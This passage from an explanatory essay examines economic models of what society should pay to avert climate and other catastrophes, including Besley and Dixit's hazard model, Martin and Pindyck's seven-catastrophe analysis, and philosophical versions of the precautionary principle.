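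The 71 years and the 8.2 per cent follow from the formula. Besley and Dixit state that in the revised version the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 per cent after 56 years and 90 per cent after 81, but the formula gives those figures for the path with reduced emissions. Without the policy, the chance reaches 50 per cent after 50 years and 90 per cent after 71.

The 16 per cent is larger than any single catastrophe in the first version could justify. If the disaster struck tomorrow, the lasting loss would be 5 per cent of consumption. Losing a full year's consumption as well would add at most 2 per cent, when spread over all future years at a 2 per cent discount rate. That makes only 7 per cent, so the calculation must allow catastrophes to recur, as the revised version explicitly does.

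With the cut in emissions, the chance of catastrophe takes 74 years to reach 90 per cent instead of 58. Besley and Dixit calculated that this delay is worth 5.8 per cent of consumption. Like Pindyck, they apply that share to GDP, which gives $1.05 trillion a year for the United States. They also tried a catastrophe a fifth as costly, which lowers consumption by 1 per cent for ever and also takes a lump sum of 20 per cent of GDP. The WTP for the cut was then 1.8 per cent, more than the 1.2 per cent that a proportional fall would have given. WTP is therefore not proportional to the size of the loss in the first version, as it is in the revised one.

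To set a budget, a finance ministry needs the second kind of figure, the WTP for a partial cut. It can compare the 5.8 per cent with the cost of the cut, but no available programme would deliver what the 16 per cent pays for.

In the revised version, the "30 per cent cut" only lowers the growth rate of emissions from 3 to 2.1 per cent a year, so emissions keep rising. The same formula can be used to value stricter policies.

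| Yearly growth in emissions | Emissions in 100 years, compared with today | WTP, as a share of GDP | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 19 times | 0 | |
| 2.1% | 8 times | 3.3% | 3.3 points |
| 1.2% | 3.3 times | 5.7% | 2.4 points |
| 0 | The same | 7.1% | 1.4 points |
| All risk removed | | 8.2% | 1.1 points |

Each further cut in emissions is worth less than the one before. The first cut looks valuable partly because the baseline puts emissions at 19 times today's level, which is hard to reconcile with forecasts of 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. A cut from a lower baseline would avert less.

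These payments continue for ever, even after the technology has solved the problem. If they stopped then, the same benefit would justify 5 per cent of GDP a year instead of 3.3. Money could also go into finding the technology sooner. Raising the yearly chance of finding it from 1 to 1.5 per cent lifts the odds of a solution within 25 years from 22 to 31 per cent, and Besley and Dixit put the WTP for that at 3.3 per cent of GDP too. Nobody knows how much research that would take.

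Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 4 per cent raises the WTP for the 30 per cent cut from 3.3 to 4.8 per cent of GDP. If GDP grows by 1 per cent a year instead of 3 and emissions still grow as before, the WTP falls to 1.1 per cent, because future losses are smaller compared with today's income. If the catastrophe costs three years' GDP instead of two, the WTP rises to 5 per cent.

### When one country acts alone

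Greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so each country's emissions raise the odds of catastrophe for all. To see how this affects a national budget, Besley and Dixit divided the world into four regions. China produces 15 per cent of GDP and 30 per cent of emissions, the United States 15 per cent of both, Europe 20 per cent of GDP and 15 per cent of emissions, and the rest of the world 50 per cent of GDP and 40 per cent of emissions.

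If every region makes the emissions cut, the benefit is worth 3.3 per cent of GDP to each. If the United States drops out and the others carry on, the benefit falls to about 2.7 per cent. Americans would still get about 80 per cent of the gain while paying nothing, which is the free-rider problem. Joining gains them only another 0.6 per cent of GDP, about $90 billion a year or a little under $300 per person. A government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would pay no more than that to join.

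If only the United States cuts emissions, the cut is worth just 0.4 per cent of its GDP. Besley and Dixit give the same figure for China, but China's emissions are twice as large, so their formula gives about 0.8 per cent. Every region gains about 0.4 per cent of its own GDP from the American cut. If the programme costs 2 per cent of American GDP, which is 0.3 per cent of world GDP, the world gains more than the programme costs, but the United States has a net loss of 1.6 per cent of its GDP.

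A country's emissions cut is worth more when others also act, 0.6 per cent rather than 0.4, which may be why governments often make conditional pledges. This happens in the model because the hazard curve levels off. If other countries let the stock grow enormously, the hazard approaches its ceiling and one country's restraint barely affects it. Besley and Dixit note that this result is not general. On another part of the curve, action by others would lower the value of a country's own cut and make free riding more tempting.

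Differences between regions make agreement harder. If growth slows to 1 per cent in the United States and Europe, a joint cut is worth only about 1 per cent of their GDP, and acting alone is worth about $18 billion a year to the United States, or 0.1 per cent of its GDP. If a catastrophe costs the United States and Europe one year's GDP, and China and the rest of the world three years' GDP, the joint cut is worth about 1.7 per cent of GDP to the first group and 5 per cent to the second. The model does not cover enforcement, though Besley and Dixit mention Nordhaus's idea of a climate club whose members penalise outsiders.

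### Is the hazard credible?

Besley and Dixit based the size of the loss on Hurricane Katrina, which hit New Orleans in 2005. The city lost 34 per cent of a year's GDP over the next three years, and destroyed property and new flood defences came to another 113 per cent. They rounded the total up to two years' GDP to allow for deaths and displacement. Applying a city's loss to the whole United States is a big step, and they concede that no such event could hit the whole country in one year at present. But they think several disasters at once could do so in fifty or sixty years.

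Besley and Dixit had no comparable evidence for the hazard, and the later years of their baseline are very hard to believe. After about 115 years without the technology, the hazard passes 50 per cent a year. Because each catastrophe costs two years' GDP, the expected annual loss then exceeds annual GDP, yet GDP keeps growing by 3 per cent. Excluding this period lowers the WTP for the cut by nearly two-fifths, from 3.3 per cent to about 2.

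The WTP also depends on the hazard in the earlier years. Changing the 20,000 in the hazard formula to 200,000 makes the hazard about a tenth as high for most of the next hundred years. The chance of a catastrophe then reaches 50 per cent after about 90 years instead of 50, and the WTP for the cut falls to 1.2 per cent of GDP.

#### The Atlantic circulation

The best scientific evidence on such hazards concerns tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes permanently or for a very long time. One much-studied example is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north and cold water back at depth. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reports that the IPCC considers a collapse before 2100 unlikely, but that scientists still disagree about whether and when one might happen.

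*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 meeting where 61 experts discussed the evidence. They broadly agreed that warming will weaken the circulation, but disagreed over whether it has weakened already and whether realistic emissions can push it past a tipping point. Direct measurements cover only about twenty years, and the group judged the statistical warning signs of an approaching collapse unreliable. Caesar (2026), however, concludes in *The AMOC is weakening* that the indirect evidence strongly supports a slowdown caused by warming.

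Estimates of the odds vary accordingly. In 2007 Zickfeld, Levermann and Kuhlbrodt reported a survey in which three experts put the chance of triggering a collapse above 40 per cent if the world warmed by 4 °C by 2100. A later study in *Nature*, covered in *Vital Atlantic Ocean currents are unlikely to completely collapse this century*, tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions, including four times as much carbon dioxide. The circulation slowed by 20 to 80 per cent but did not collapse completely in any model. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) cites an experiment with a single model in which the circulation collapsed in two of ten runs. This suggests a 20 per cent chance, but with so few runs the chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

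The hazard may also depend on how fast greenhouse gases accumulate, but Besley and Dixit's formula ties it to the stock of gases alone. In the climate model that van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) used in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, the Atlantic overturning circulation collapsed at about 2 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year. When carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation did not collapse even at 5.5 °C. The actual rise averaged 2.6 parts per million a year between 2015 and 2025.

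This would strengthen the case for cutting emissions early, because slowing the rise would lower the risk even if the stock eventually reached the same level. But the result comes from one model, in which van Westen and colleagues first brought the circulation closer to collapse by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic. They were correcting a known bias that makes the simulated circulation too stable, and the right size of the correction is uncertain. With a smaller correction, the circulation recovered in a mid-range emissions scenario where the larger one had led to collapse.

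For a budget, how much cutting emissions reduces the hazard matters more than the hazard's level, and the Atlantic simulations are directly relevant to this. With the larger correction, the circulation recovered under low emissions but began to collapse around 2110 in the middling scenario and around 2060 in the high one. These results don't support a particular figure for the hazard, and a 90 per cent chance of a worldwide disaster within 58 or 71 years goes well beyond them. But Besley and Dixit's catastrophe can take many forms, including storms and droughts, so a low probability of collapse in the Atlantic does not refute them.

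#### What tipping points add to the bill

Economists usually express the cost of tipping points through the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm done by one more tonne of emissions. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, combined existing models of eight tipping points, including the loss of the polar ice sheets and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Together, the tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance that they more than double it.

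Roberts's *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late* gives the US government's social cost of carbon at the time as $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so stopping one year's emissions would be worth about $2 trillion, or 2 per cent of world GDP. Raising the cost per tonne by 25 per cent would add half a percentage point, and doubling it would add two.

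According to Roberts, thawing permafrost and methane from the sea floor add the most to this estimate, while a slower Atlantic circulation slightly reduces it by sheltering parts of Europe from warming. That reduction is questionable, because the calculation counts the circulation's effect on national temperatures but not the strong changes in rainfall and sea level around the North Atlantic that experts in the 2007 survey also expected. In a 2022 reply to critics, Dietz and colleagues agreed that their numbers were "probable underestimates", since they leave out some tipping points, some links between them and some kinds of damage.

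Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, found a much larger effect. In their model without random shocks, the social cost of carbon in 2005 is about $37 per ton of carbon, or $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. Adding an irreversible tipping event of unknown date and size, along with risks to economic growth, raises it to $125 per ton of carbon, and other plausible assumptions about tipping give $354. The increase comes partly from risk aversion, which they set at a level consistent with what people pay to avoid economic risk. Their tipping events are bad but not catastrophic, so a high value for cutting emissions does not depend on the extreme outcomes whose odds are hardest to estimate.

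## Martin and Pindyck: climate among seven catastrophes

Stern, Weitzman, Pindyck, and Besley and Dixit each asked what society should pay to prevent one kind of disaster. Pandemics, terrorism and earthquakes threaten the same consumption, and preventing them would use some of it. Martin and Pindyck show that a share that looks justified for climate alone can be too high once society also pays to prevent other disasters. Cost-benefit analysis normally judges each project separately. This works for a dam, which hardly changes what a country consumes, but averting a catastrophe changes consumption enough to alter the value of every other project. Separate studies could also justify spending more than society has, as would happen if six of them each justified spending 20 per cent of consumption.

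### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Suppose consumption is 1 today and would be 1 at some later date, but two catastrophes will strike on that date unless society pays to avert them. Each halves consumption, so later consumption is a half if society averts one and a quarter if it averts neither. With η = 2 and no discounting, welfare is minus the sum of 1/C over the two dates, where C is consumption, so doing nothing gives −(1 + 4) = −5.

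If society averts one catastrophe by giving up a share w of consumption at both dates, welfare is −(1 + 2)/(1−w). This equals −5, the welfare from averting neither, when w is 40 per cent, so the WTP to avert either one alone is 40 per cent. Averting both gives −(1 + 1)/(1−w), so the WTP for both is 60 per cent, well below the 80 per cent sum of the separate WTPs.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption, and that the second 35 per cent comes out of the consumption left after the first.

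| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project passes the usual test, since its benefit of 40 per cent exceeds its cost of 35 per cent. Yet society does best by averting either catastrophe and living with the other. The benefit is 40 per cent only if the other catastrophe is still coming. Once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only a third of consumption, less than its cost.

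Martin and Pindyck call the other disasters background risk. A society made poorer by these disasters has fewer dollars to lose, which lowers the value of averting a catastrophe, but each dollar matters more, which raises it. If η is above 1, the second effect is stronger and background risk raises the WTP. At η = 1 the two effects cancel, and society can judge each project separately.

### Benefits add, costs multiply

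In the full model, consumption grows at a rate g, and each type of catastrophe strikes at random with a constant hazard λ. When it strikes, a random fraction z of consumption survives, and the loss is permanent. Catastrophes of the same type can strike again and again. Each type then adds a yearly amount a to the growth of expected C^(1−η), which measures how badly off people are:

a = λ × (E[z^(1−η)] − 1)

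Adding up all future years, with time preference δ, gives a total harm proportional to

1/(ρ − A), where ρ = δ + g(η−1)

and A is the sum of the a's for all types. Averting a catastrophe removes its a from A. If society averts several, it divides the total harm by

1 + (sum of their B's), where B = a/(ρ − A)

The benefits therefore add. On the cost side, a permanent tax τ multiplies the total harm by (1−τ)^(1−η), which Martin and Pindyck write as 1 + K. Each further tax falls on what the earlier ones leave, so the costs multiply. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that maximises

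(1 + sum of B) / (product of all 1 + K)

If society is going to avert catastrophe 1 anyway, averting catastrophe 2 as well is worthwhile only if

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

For a project considered alone, the ratio need only exceed 1. Martin and Pindyck give an example with η = 3, in which averting catastrophe 1 is worth 60 per cent of consumption, and averting catastrophe 2 is worth 20 per cent and costs 10 per cent. B₂/K₂ is 2.4, but the hurdle is 6.25 if society also averts catastrophe 1. Averting catastrophe 2 is then worth only 4.3 per cent of consumption, less than half its cost.

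Picking the best project first and then adding the next best can also miss the best combination. Suppose η = 2, project X costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption, and projects Y and Z each cost 20 per cent and are worth 37.5 per cent. X is the best single choice, equivalent to raising consumption by 33 per cent for ever. A government that started with X would add Y and stop, gaining 39 per cent. It would have gained 41 per cent from Y and Z without X. The only sure method is to compare every combination, and there are 128 for seven catastrophes.

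Many small projects create the same problem as a few large ones. If averting each disaster on a long list costs 1.5 per cent of consumption and is worth 2 per cent, society should avert 17 of them at η = 2 but only 6 at η = 4.

### The seven catastrophes

To show how the rule works, Martin and Pindyck collected rough figures for seven catastrophes and set both δ and g at 2 per cent. Each WTP is for averting one catastrophe while the other six remain a threat. The costs and WTPs are shares of consumption.

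| Catastrophe | Hazard per year | Expected loss | Cost | WTP, η = 2 | Avert? | WTP, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.6% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
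| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |
| All seven | | | 15.8% | 33.9% | | 44.2% | |

The WTP exceeds the cost in every row, so by the usual test society should avert all seven catastrophes. But the best policy averts only five at η = 2, leaving out climate and earthquakes, and only four at η = 4, including climate.

Martin and Pindyck counted warming of 5 to 7 °C as catastrophic. Taking the pessimistic end of the published estimates, they assumed a 20 per cent chance of it within 50 or 60 years, which gives a hazard of 0.4 per cent a year. Estimates of the loss ranged from 10 to 30 per cent of GDP, so they used 20 per cent. They assumed that preventing the catastrophe means holding greenhouse gases to 450 parts per million. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, would have cost 1 to 3 per cent of GDP, and they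 doubled the middle of that range to get a cost of 4 per cent.

The loss varies from one catastrophe to the next. For climate, the chance that less than a fraction x of consumption survives is x⁴, so one climate catastrophe in sixteen destroys more than half of consumption. With η = 2, the average of 1/z is 4/3 and a is 0.004 × 1/3, or 0.00133. As ρ is 0.04, averting climate catastrophe would be worth 0.00133/0.04, or 3.3 per cent, if climate were the only danger. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, list this figure beside the 4.8 per cent it is worth with background risk included. Once society has averted the five catastrophes in the best set, only earthquakes remain in the background, and averting climate catastrophe is worth 3.4 per cent, less than the 4 per cent it costs.

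With η = 4, the WTP to avert a climate catastrophe is 5.3 per cent if it is the only threat and 18.0 per cent if society also faces the other six. Most of the difference comes from the mega-virus, since averting it alone would lower the 18.0 per cent to 7.6. Once society has averted the other three catastrophes in the best set, the WTP for climate is 6.0 per cent, which is enough to justify the 4 per cent cost. The 18 per cent is a poor guide to a climate budget because it applies only if society leaves itself exposed to a mega-virus that it could avert for 2 per cent.

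Martin and Pindyck call it misleading to study climate in isolation, as earlier work did, but isolation gives the right answer in their own table. A catastrophe worth averting when considered entirely alone always belongs in the best set, because averting the others can't lower its value any further. In the table, this test picks out exactly the best sets at both values of η. The mistake is to count the other disasters as background risk and then pay to avert them as well. The test can still reject a catastrophe that society should avert. In the example with two catastrophes, averting either one alone would be worth 33 per cent and cost 35, yet society should avert one of them.

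### How firm is the verdict on climate?

The table below extends the calculation to other values of η, with all other figures unchanged.

| Risk aversion | WTP for climate alone | With the other six as background | With the rest of the best set averted | Worth 4%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | Yes |
| η = 2 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 3.4% | No |
| η = 3 | 3.4% | 6.5% | 3.6% | No |
| η = 4 | 5.3% | 18.0% | 6.0% | Yes |

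The verdict changes twice as η rises from 1 to 4. Going from 1 to 2 mostly reduces the weight on losses to richer descendants, as in Pindyck's estimate, while going from 3 to 4 mostly increases the weight on the deepest losses. Time preference matters as much. With η = 2 and Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent, averting climate catastrophe would be worth 6.3 per cent by itself and would join the best set.

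Small changes in the inputs have the same effect. At η = 2, an expected loss of 23 per cent instead of 20, or a hazard of 0.5 per cent instead of 0.4, would bring climate into the best set. At η = 4, an expected loss of 18 per cent would remove it. Both changes in expected loss are small compared with the range of 10 to 30 per cent from which Martin and Pindyck chose. They describe their numbers as "speculative and largely illustrative", and a government can't use the table to decide whether to act on climate.

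#### The tail of the losses

The conclusion at η = 4 also depends on the rare climate catastrophes that destroy most of consumption. If every climate catastrophe destroyed exactly 20 per cent of consumption, averting them would be worth less than 2 per cent in the best plan, and climate would drop out of the plan.

Martin and Pindyck's formula works only if the losses are not too fat-tailed. The tail is described by a parameter β, which is lower when losses are larger and must exceed η − 1 for every catastrophe. For climate β is 4, so expected utility becomes infinitely negative once η reaches 5, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. With all seven catastrophes together, the sum of the a's reaches ρ at a lower η, about 4.3, where the WTP to avert them all is 100 per cent of consumption. The WTPs in the η = 4 column are so large because they are close to this limit.

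#### A constant hazard and repeated disasters

Martin and Pindyck concede that the climate hazard probably rises over time, as Besley and Dixit assumed. This has a limited effect on the result because the calculation uses a 4 per cent discount rate at η = 2. If the hazard doubled after 55 years, averting climate catastrophe alone would be worth about 3.7 per cent instead of 3.3, still less than its cost.

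The model also lets climate catastrophes recur, although Martin and Pindyck think one would more plausibly happen only once. The 2014 working-paper version of their article gives a formula for a catastrophe that can't recur. In its main example, with a 2 per cent hazard and an expected loss of a quarter, the WTP is 14 per cent if the disaster can happen only once and 25 per cent if it can recur. The gap is smaller for climate, because the hazard is so low that a second catastrophe would usually be centuries away. Ruling out recurrence lowers the WTP for climate, considered alone, from 3.3 to 2.9 per cent at η = 2 and from 5.3 to 4.4 per cent at η = 4.

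#### What the 4 per cent buys

The table assumes that spending 4 per cent of consumption removes the climate risk completely. But on Weitzman's fat-tailed curve, stabilising greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 700 removes only about three-quarters of the chance of 6 °C of warming. Martin and Pindyck's model can handle partial cuts, since removing a fraction of the hazard yields the same fraction of B. A policy that removed three-quarters of the hazard would be worth 3.6 per cent at η = 2, even with all the other disasters in the background. That is less than its 4 per cent cost, so it would fail the usual test too. At η = 4 it would be worth 4.7 per cent in the best plan, just above its cost.

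The cost estimate also started as a share of GDP. Four per cent of GDP is about 5.6 per cent of consumption. At that cost, climate only narrowly stays in the best set when η = 4.

The table compares projects as if climate, floods and storms were independent, although warming makes heavy rain and storms worse. Martin and Pindyck show how to bundle related dangers that one policy would reduce, but they don't do it for these three. They also assume that costs and losses change the level of consumption. If both changed its growth rate instead, the projects would no longer affect one another and the usual cost-benefit rule would apply. They think a growth effect is much less reasonable for costs, though Pindyck had earlier preferred one for climate damage.

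### Catastrophes that kill

The seven-catastrophe table measures each catastrophe by the consumption lost. This suits a financial crisis but not the Spanish flu of 1918 and 1919, which killed 4 to 5 per cent of people in Europe and the United States while hardly changing what the survivors consumed. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) extend the model to catastrophes that kill a random fraction of the population.

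Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into consumption using the value of a statistical life, which on average is about seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime. With η = 2, one person's death is as bad as cutting that person's consumption by 88 per cent. A disaster that kills 5 per cent of the population is as bad as one that cuts everyone's consumption by 26 per cent, or by 21 per cent if η = 4. So a given percentage of deaths does far more harm than the same percentage of lost consumption, at least when the percentage is small.

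Martin and Pindyck applied this to pandemics, with sharp economic contractions as the background risk. Assuming an average death rate of about 4 per cent and η = 3, they found that society would pay about 10 per cent of consumption to eliminate a 2 per cent annual risk of a pandemic. With a 4 per cent annual risk and a more severe risk of contractions, it would pay about 18 per cent. The background risk accounts for 35 to 40 per cent of these amounts. The risk of pandemics likewise raises the amount society would pay to prevent contractions.

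The rule that benefits add and costs multiply fails for catastrophes that kill, because they divide people into the living and the dead. Finding the best policy means calculating welfare separately for each combination. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an earlier draft by Pindyck and Martin (2017), did this for nuclear terrorism and a mega-virus that kills 5 per cent of people, with averting each costing 5 per cent of consumption. Averting both was usually best. At η = 4, however, society should avert only nuclear terrorism if a life is worth three lifetimes' consumption instead of seven, and only the virus if the population has stopped growing. They note that paying to avert a major pandemic might crowd out a policy against extreme climate change.

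The value of a statistical life is derived from small risks, so it gives odd results when applied to whole populations. If each life is worth seven times lifetime consumption, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next forty years. Martin and Pindyck accept that this overstates what society would pay. Even if a life is worth only two or three times lifetime consumption, they put the WTP to avert pandemics at 4 to 9 per cent.

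The climate row in the seven-catastrophe table includes no deaths. For pandemics, Martin and Pindyck treated each percentage point of deaths as five points of lost consumption. If a climate catastrophe also killed 1 per cent of the world's population, about 80 million people, the same conversion would raise the expected climate loss from 20 to 25 per cent. At η = 2, averting climate catastrophe alone would then be worth 5 per cent of consumption, and it would belong in the best set. At η = 4, the formula holds only for β above 3, but the added deaths would lower β to exactly 3, so the WTP would rise to all of consumption.

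## Precautionary principles: from the 1992 climate convention to solvency limits

Martin and Pindyck's advice on climate at η = 2 reverses if the hazard is 0.5 per cent a year instead of 0.4, and nobody can measure the hazard that precisely. Precautionary principles are rules for acting against serious harm before anyone knows how likely it is. Governments accepted one for climate in 1992 in the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC).

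### What Article 3.3 requires

Under Article 3.3 of the 1992 climate convention, countries "should take precautionary measures to anticipate, prevent or minimize the causes of climate change". Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they should not postpone these measures because the science is not fully certain. The measures should also be cost-effective, so that they secure global benefits at the lowest possible cost.

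Article 3.3 of the climate convention commits a government to very little. It uses "should", which is weaker than "shall", the usual word for a duty in a treaty. The Rio Declaration, also from 1992, uses "shall" in an almost identical sentence, but it is not a binding treaty. Article 3.3 rules out only one argument for delay, that the science is not yet fully certain, and hardly anyone makes that argument. The main disputes are over how much to do, and a government that spends 0.1 per cent of GDP can claim to comply as easily as one that spends 10 per cent.

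The cost-effectiveness condition doesn't determine how much to spend either. Cost-benefit analysis is used to decide how far a policy should go, whereas a cost-effective policy is the cheapest way to reach a goal already chosen. Other parts of Article 3 imply that the burden should differ between countries, because rich countries should take the lead and poor ones should not bear a disproportionate share.

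Some versions are stricter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The owner of a coal-fired power station, for example, would have to show that its emissions are safe. But this version doesn't specify how much to spend either, so philosophers have tried to turn precaution into a decision rule that could.

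### Maximin and its missing ceiling

The best-known candidate is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose consumption will be 100 if the climate turns out mild and 10 if it turns out catastrophic. Society can remove the danger by spending s, which leaves it with 100 − s in both cases. The worst outcome is 10 without the spending and 100 − s with it, so under maximin any s below 90 is worth spending. A society that followed the rule would spend 89 and keep 11 for certain to avoid a chance of being left with 10, whether that chance was one in two or one in a billion.

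Maximin is equivalent to expected utility with unlimited risk aversion. If the catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance, willingness to pay to avert it rises from 31 per cent of consumption when risk aversion (η) is 2 to 89 per cent when η is 50. At η = 50, it is still 88 per cent if the chance is only 0.1 per cent.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that maximin is the core of precaution, but only under four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them:

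1. Nobody can know the odds, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
2. People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The second condition sets the missing upper limit on spending. If the climate turns out mild, a society that paid s has lost s for nothing, and maximin is reasonable only if it would hardly miss that amount. One way to judge the loss is by the delay it causes. In an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, a permanent loss of 3 per cent means reaching any given income a year and a half later. A loss of 10 per cent means a delay of five years, and 30 per cent means eighteen. A rich country could reasonably call a year and a half a small loss, and perhaps five years, but not eighteen. In a country where many people go hungry, even 3 per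 cent may be too much. Gardiner's rule therefore supports spending a few per cent of consumption in rich countries, but this depends on a judgement about what people would hardly miss.

The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary gain can outweigh them. This removes most of the ceiling on spending, since the comforts society gives up no longer count against the ruin it avoids. The only limit left is that the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable. If people need at least 40 for a decent life, society could spend as much as 60.

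Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that Gardiner's conditions cover only easy cases, since most decision rules recommend a precaution that is sure to work and costs almost nothing. The example supports this: with η = 2, expected utility also approves a payment of 3 once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 0.34 per cent. The conditions therefore give little guidance on payments of 10 or 20, where the rules disagree. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the idea of a core, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation better match our intuitions about precaution. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, nevertheless call Gardiner's paper seminal and report that a precautionary principle for possible catastrophes is gaining advocates.

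A more serious problem is that climate policy makes catastrophe less likely but does not rule it out. The worst outcome after society spends s is therefore 10 − s, which is worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing, so maximin rules out the spending. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts this implication in his example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink the water. He sets the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. If the treatment fails, the total is −17, so under maximin the lake should not be treated, and Hansson regards this as the precautionary choice.

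Gardiner's fourth condition lets maximin approve climate spending again if the spending makes a catastrophe too unlikely to be realistic, because the catastrophe then drops out of the comparison. But deciding how unlikely that is requires a probability after all.

### Sunstein and Steel on limits to precaution

The Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of strong precautionary principles, but he has proposed narrower ones. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) argues for precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of acting come now and the benefits much later. Finally, a danger with unknown odds differs from one with known odds.

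These reasons lead to different shares. In the example with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 4.5, so a government that had been ignoring the danger should start by paying up to 4.5. The point about politicians is a reason to commit the money early, not to spend more in total. Only unknown odds could justify spending more than the expected loss, and the principle gives no figure for the extra.

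Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, adds the principle that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. If society will learn in time whether the catastrophe is coming, and could then remove the danger for 5, the option has an expected value of up to 4.25, which is the expected loss of 4.5 minus a 5 per cent chance of having to pay 5. The option is worth nothing if the warning comes too late, which is likely because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

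Steel's answer is proportionality, meaning that a precaution should correspond to the threat. He divides this into two tests, consistency and efficiency. Versions of the precautionary principle differ in how much harm and evidence they require before they call for action, and consistency means that the version that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that society should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

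One version of the principle calls for preventing any plausible loss of at least half of consumption. In the example, where consumption is 100 and the possible loss is 90, it justifies action but rules out any precaution that might itself cost 50 or more. It therefore excludes a programme that costs 20 but could plausibly set off a depression costing another 30. If society can remove the danger for 3, the efficient amount to spend is 3. Lowering the threshold to 10 would cover many more dangers but limit spending on each to less than 10.

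This is the most usable of the philosophical versions, because the same standard of harm triggers action and sets the ceiling. Spending 2 or 3 per cent of consumption on climate passes easily, since it is hard to see how that could cost society half its consumption. But efficiency only ranks precautions that reduce the risk by the same amount, so it does not determine whether to pay 3 per cent for a small reduction or 10 per cent for a large one.

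### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, apply the strongest form of precaution only to ruin, meaning total, irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. They leave smaller and local harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Taleb and colleagues base one of their arguments on repetition. A gambler who loses everything can't return to the table, and mathematicians call such a point an absorbing barrier. If a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin looks reasonable once, it looks just as reasonable the next time. After about 6,900 such risks the chance of ruin reaches 50 per cent, and after about 23,000 it reaches 90 per cent. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

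This holds only if people keep taking risks of the same size. Suppose the chance of ruin is 0.5 per cent this year and halves every fifty years as the world cuts emissions. The chance that ruin ever happens is then about 30 per cent, which is alarming but does not make ruin inevitable. Cutting emissions faster would lower that chance, so the benefit of faster cuts can still be weighed against their cost.

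Their other argument is that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite and no finite gain can outweigh it. Like Weitzman's theorem without a floor, this gives no way to choose between two policies that both leave some chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating natural risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But mass extinctions have occurred, as they acknowledge, and a species can die out even if the planet survives.

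If a consumption level of 10 counts as ruin, the rule proposed by Taleb and colleagues allows the same payments as maximin, up to 90. But it may not count as ruin, because a society that lost nine-tenths of its consumption would recover in about 116 years at 2 per cent growth. The loss would be terrible but not permanent. The rule would then cover only the possibility that warming ends civilisation for good, for which the evidence is much weaker than for severe economic loss. The rule's results also depend heavily on which dangers are classed as risks of ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops but not nuclear power, and many scientists would disagree.

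### A tolerable chance of ruin

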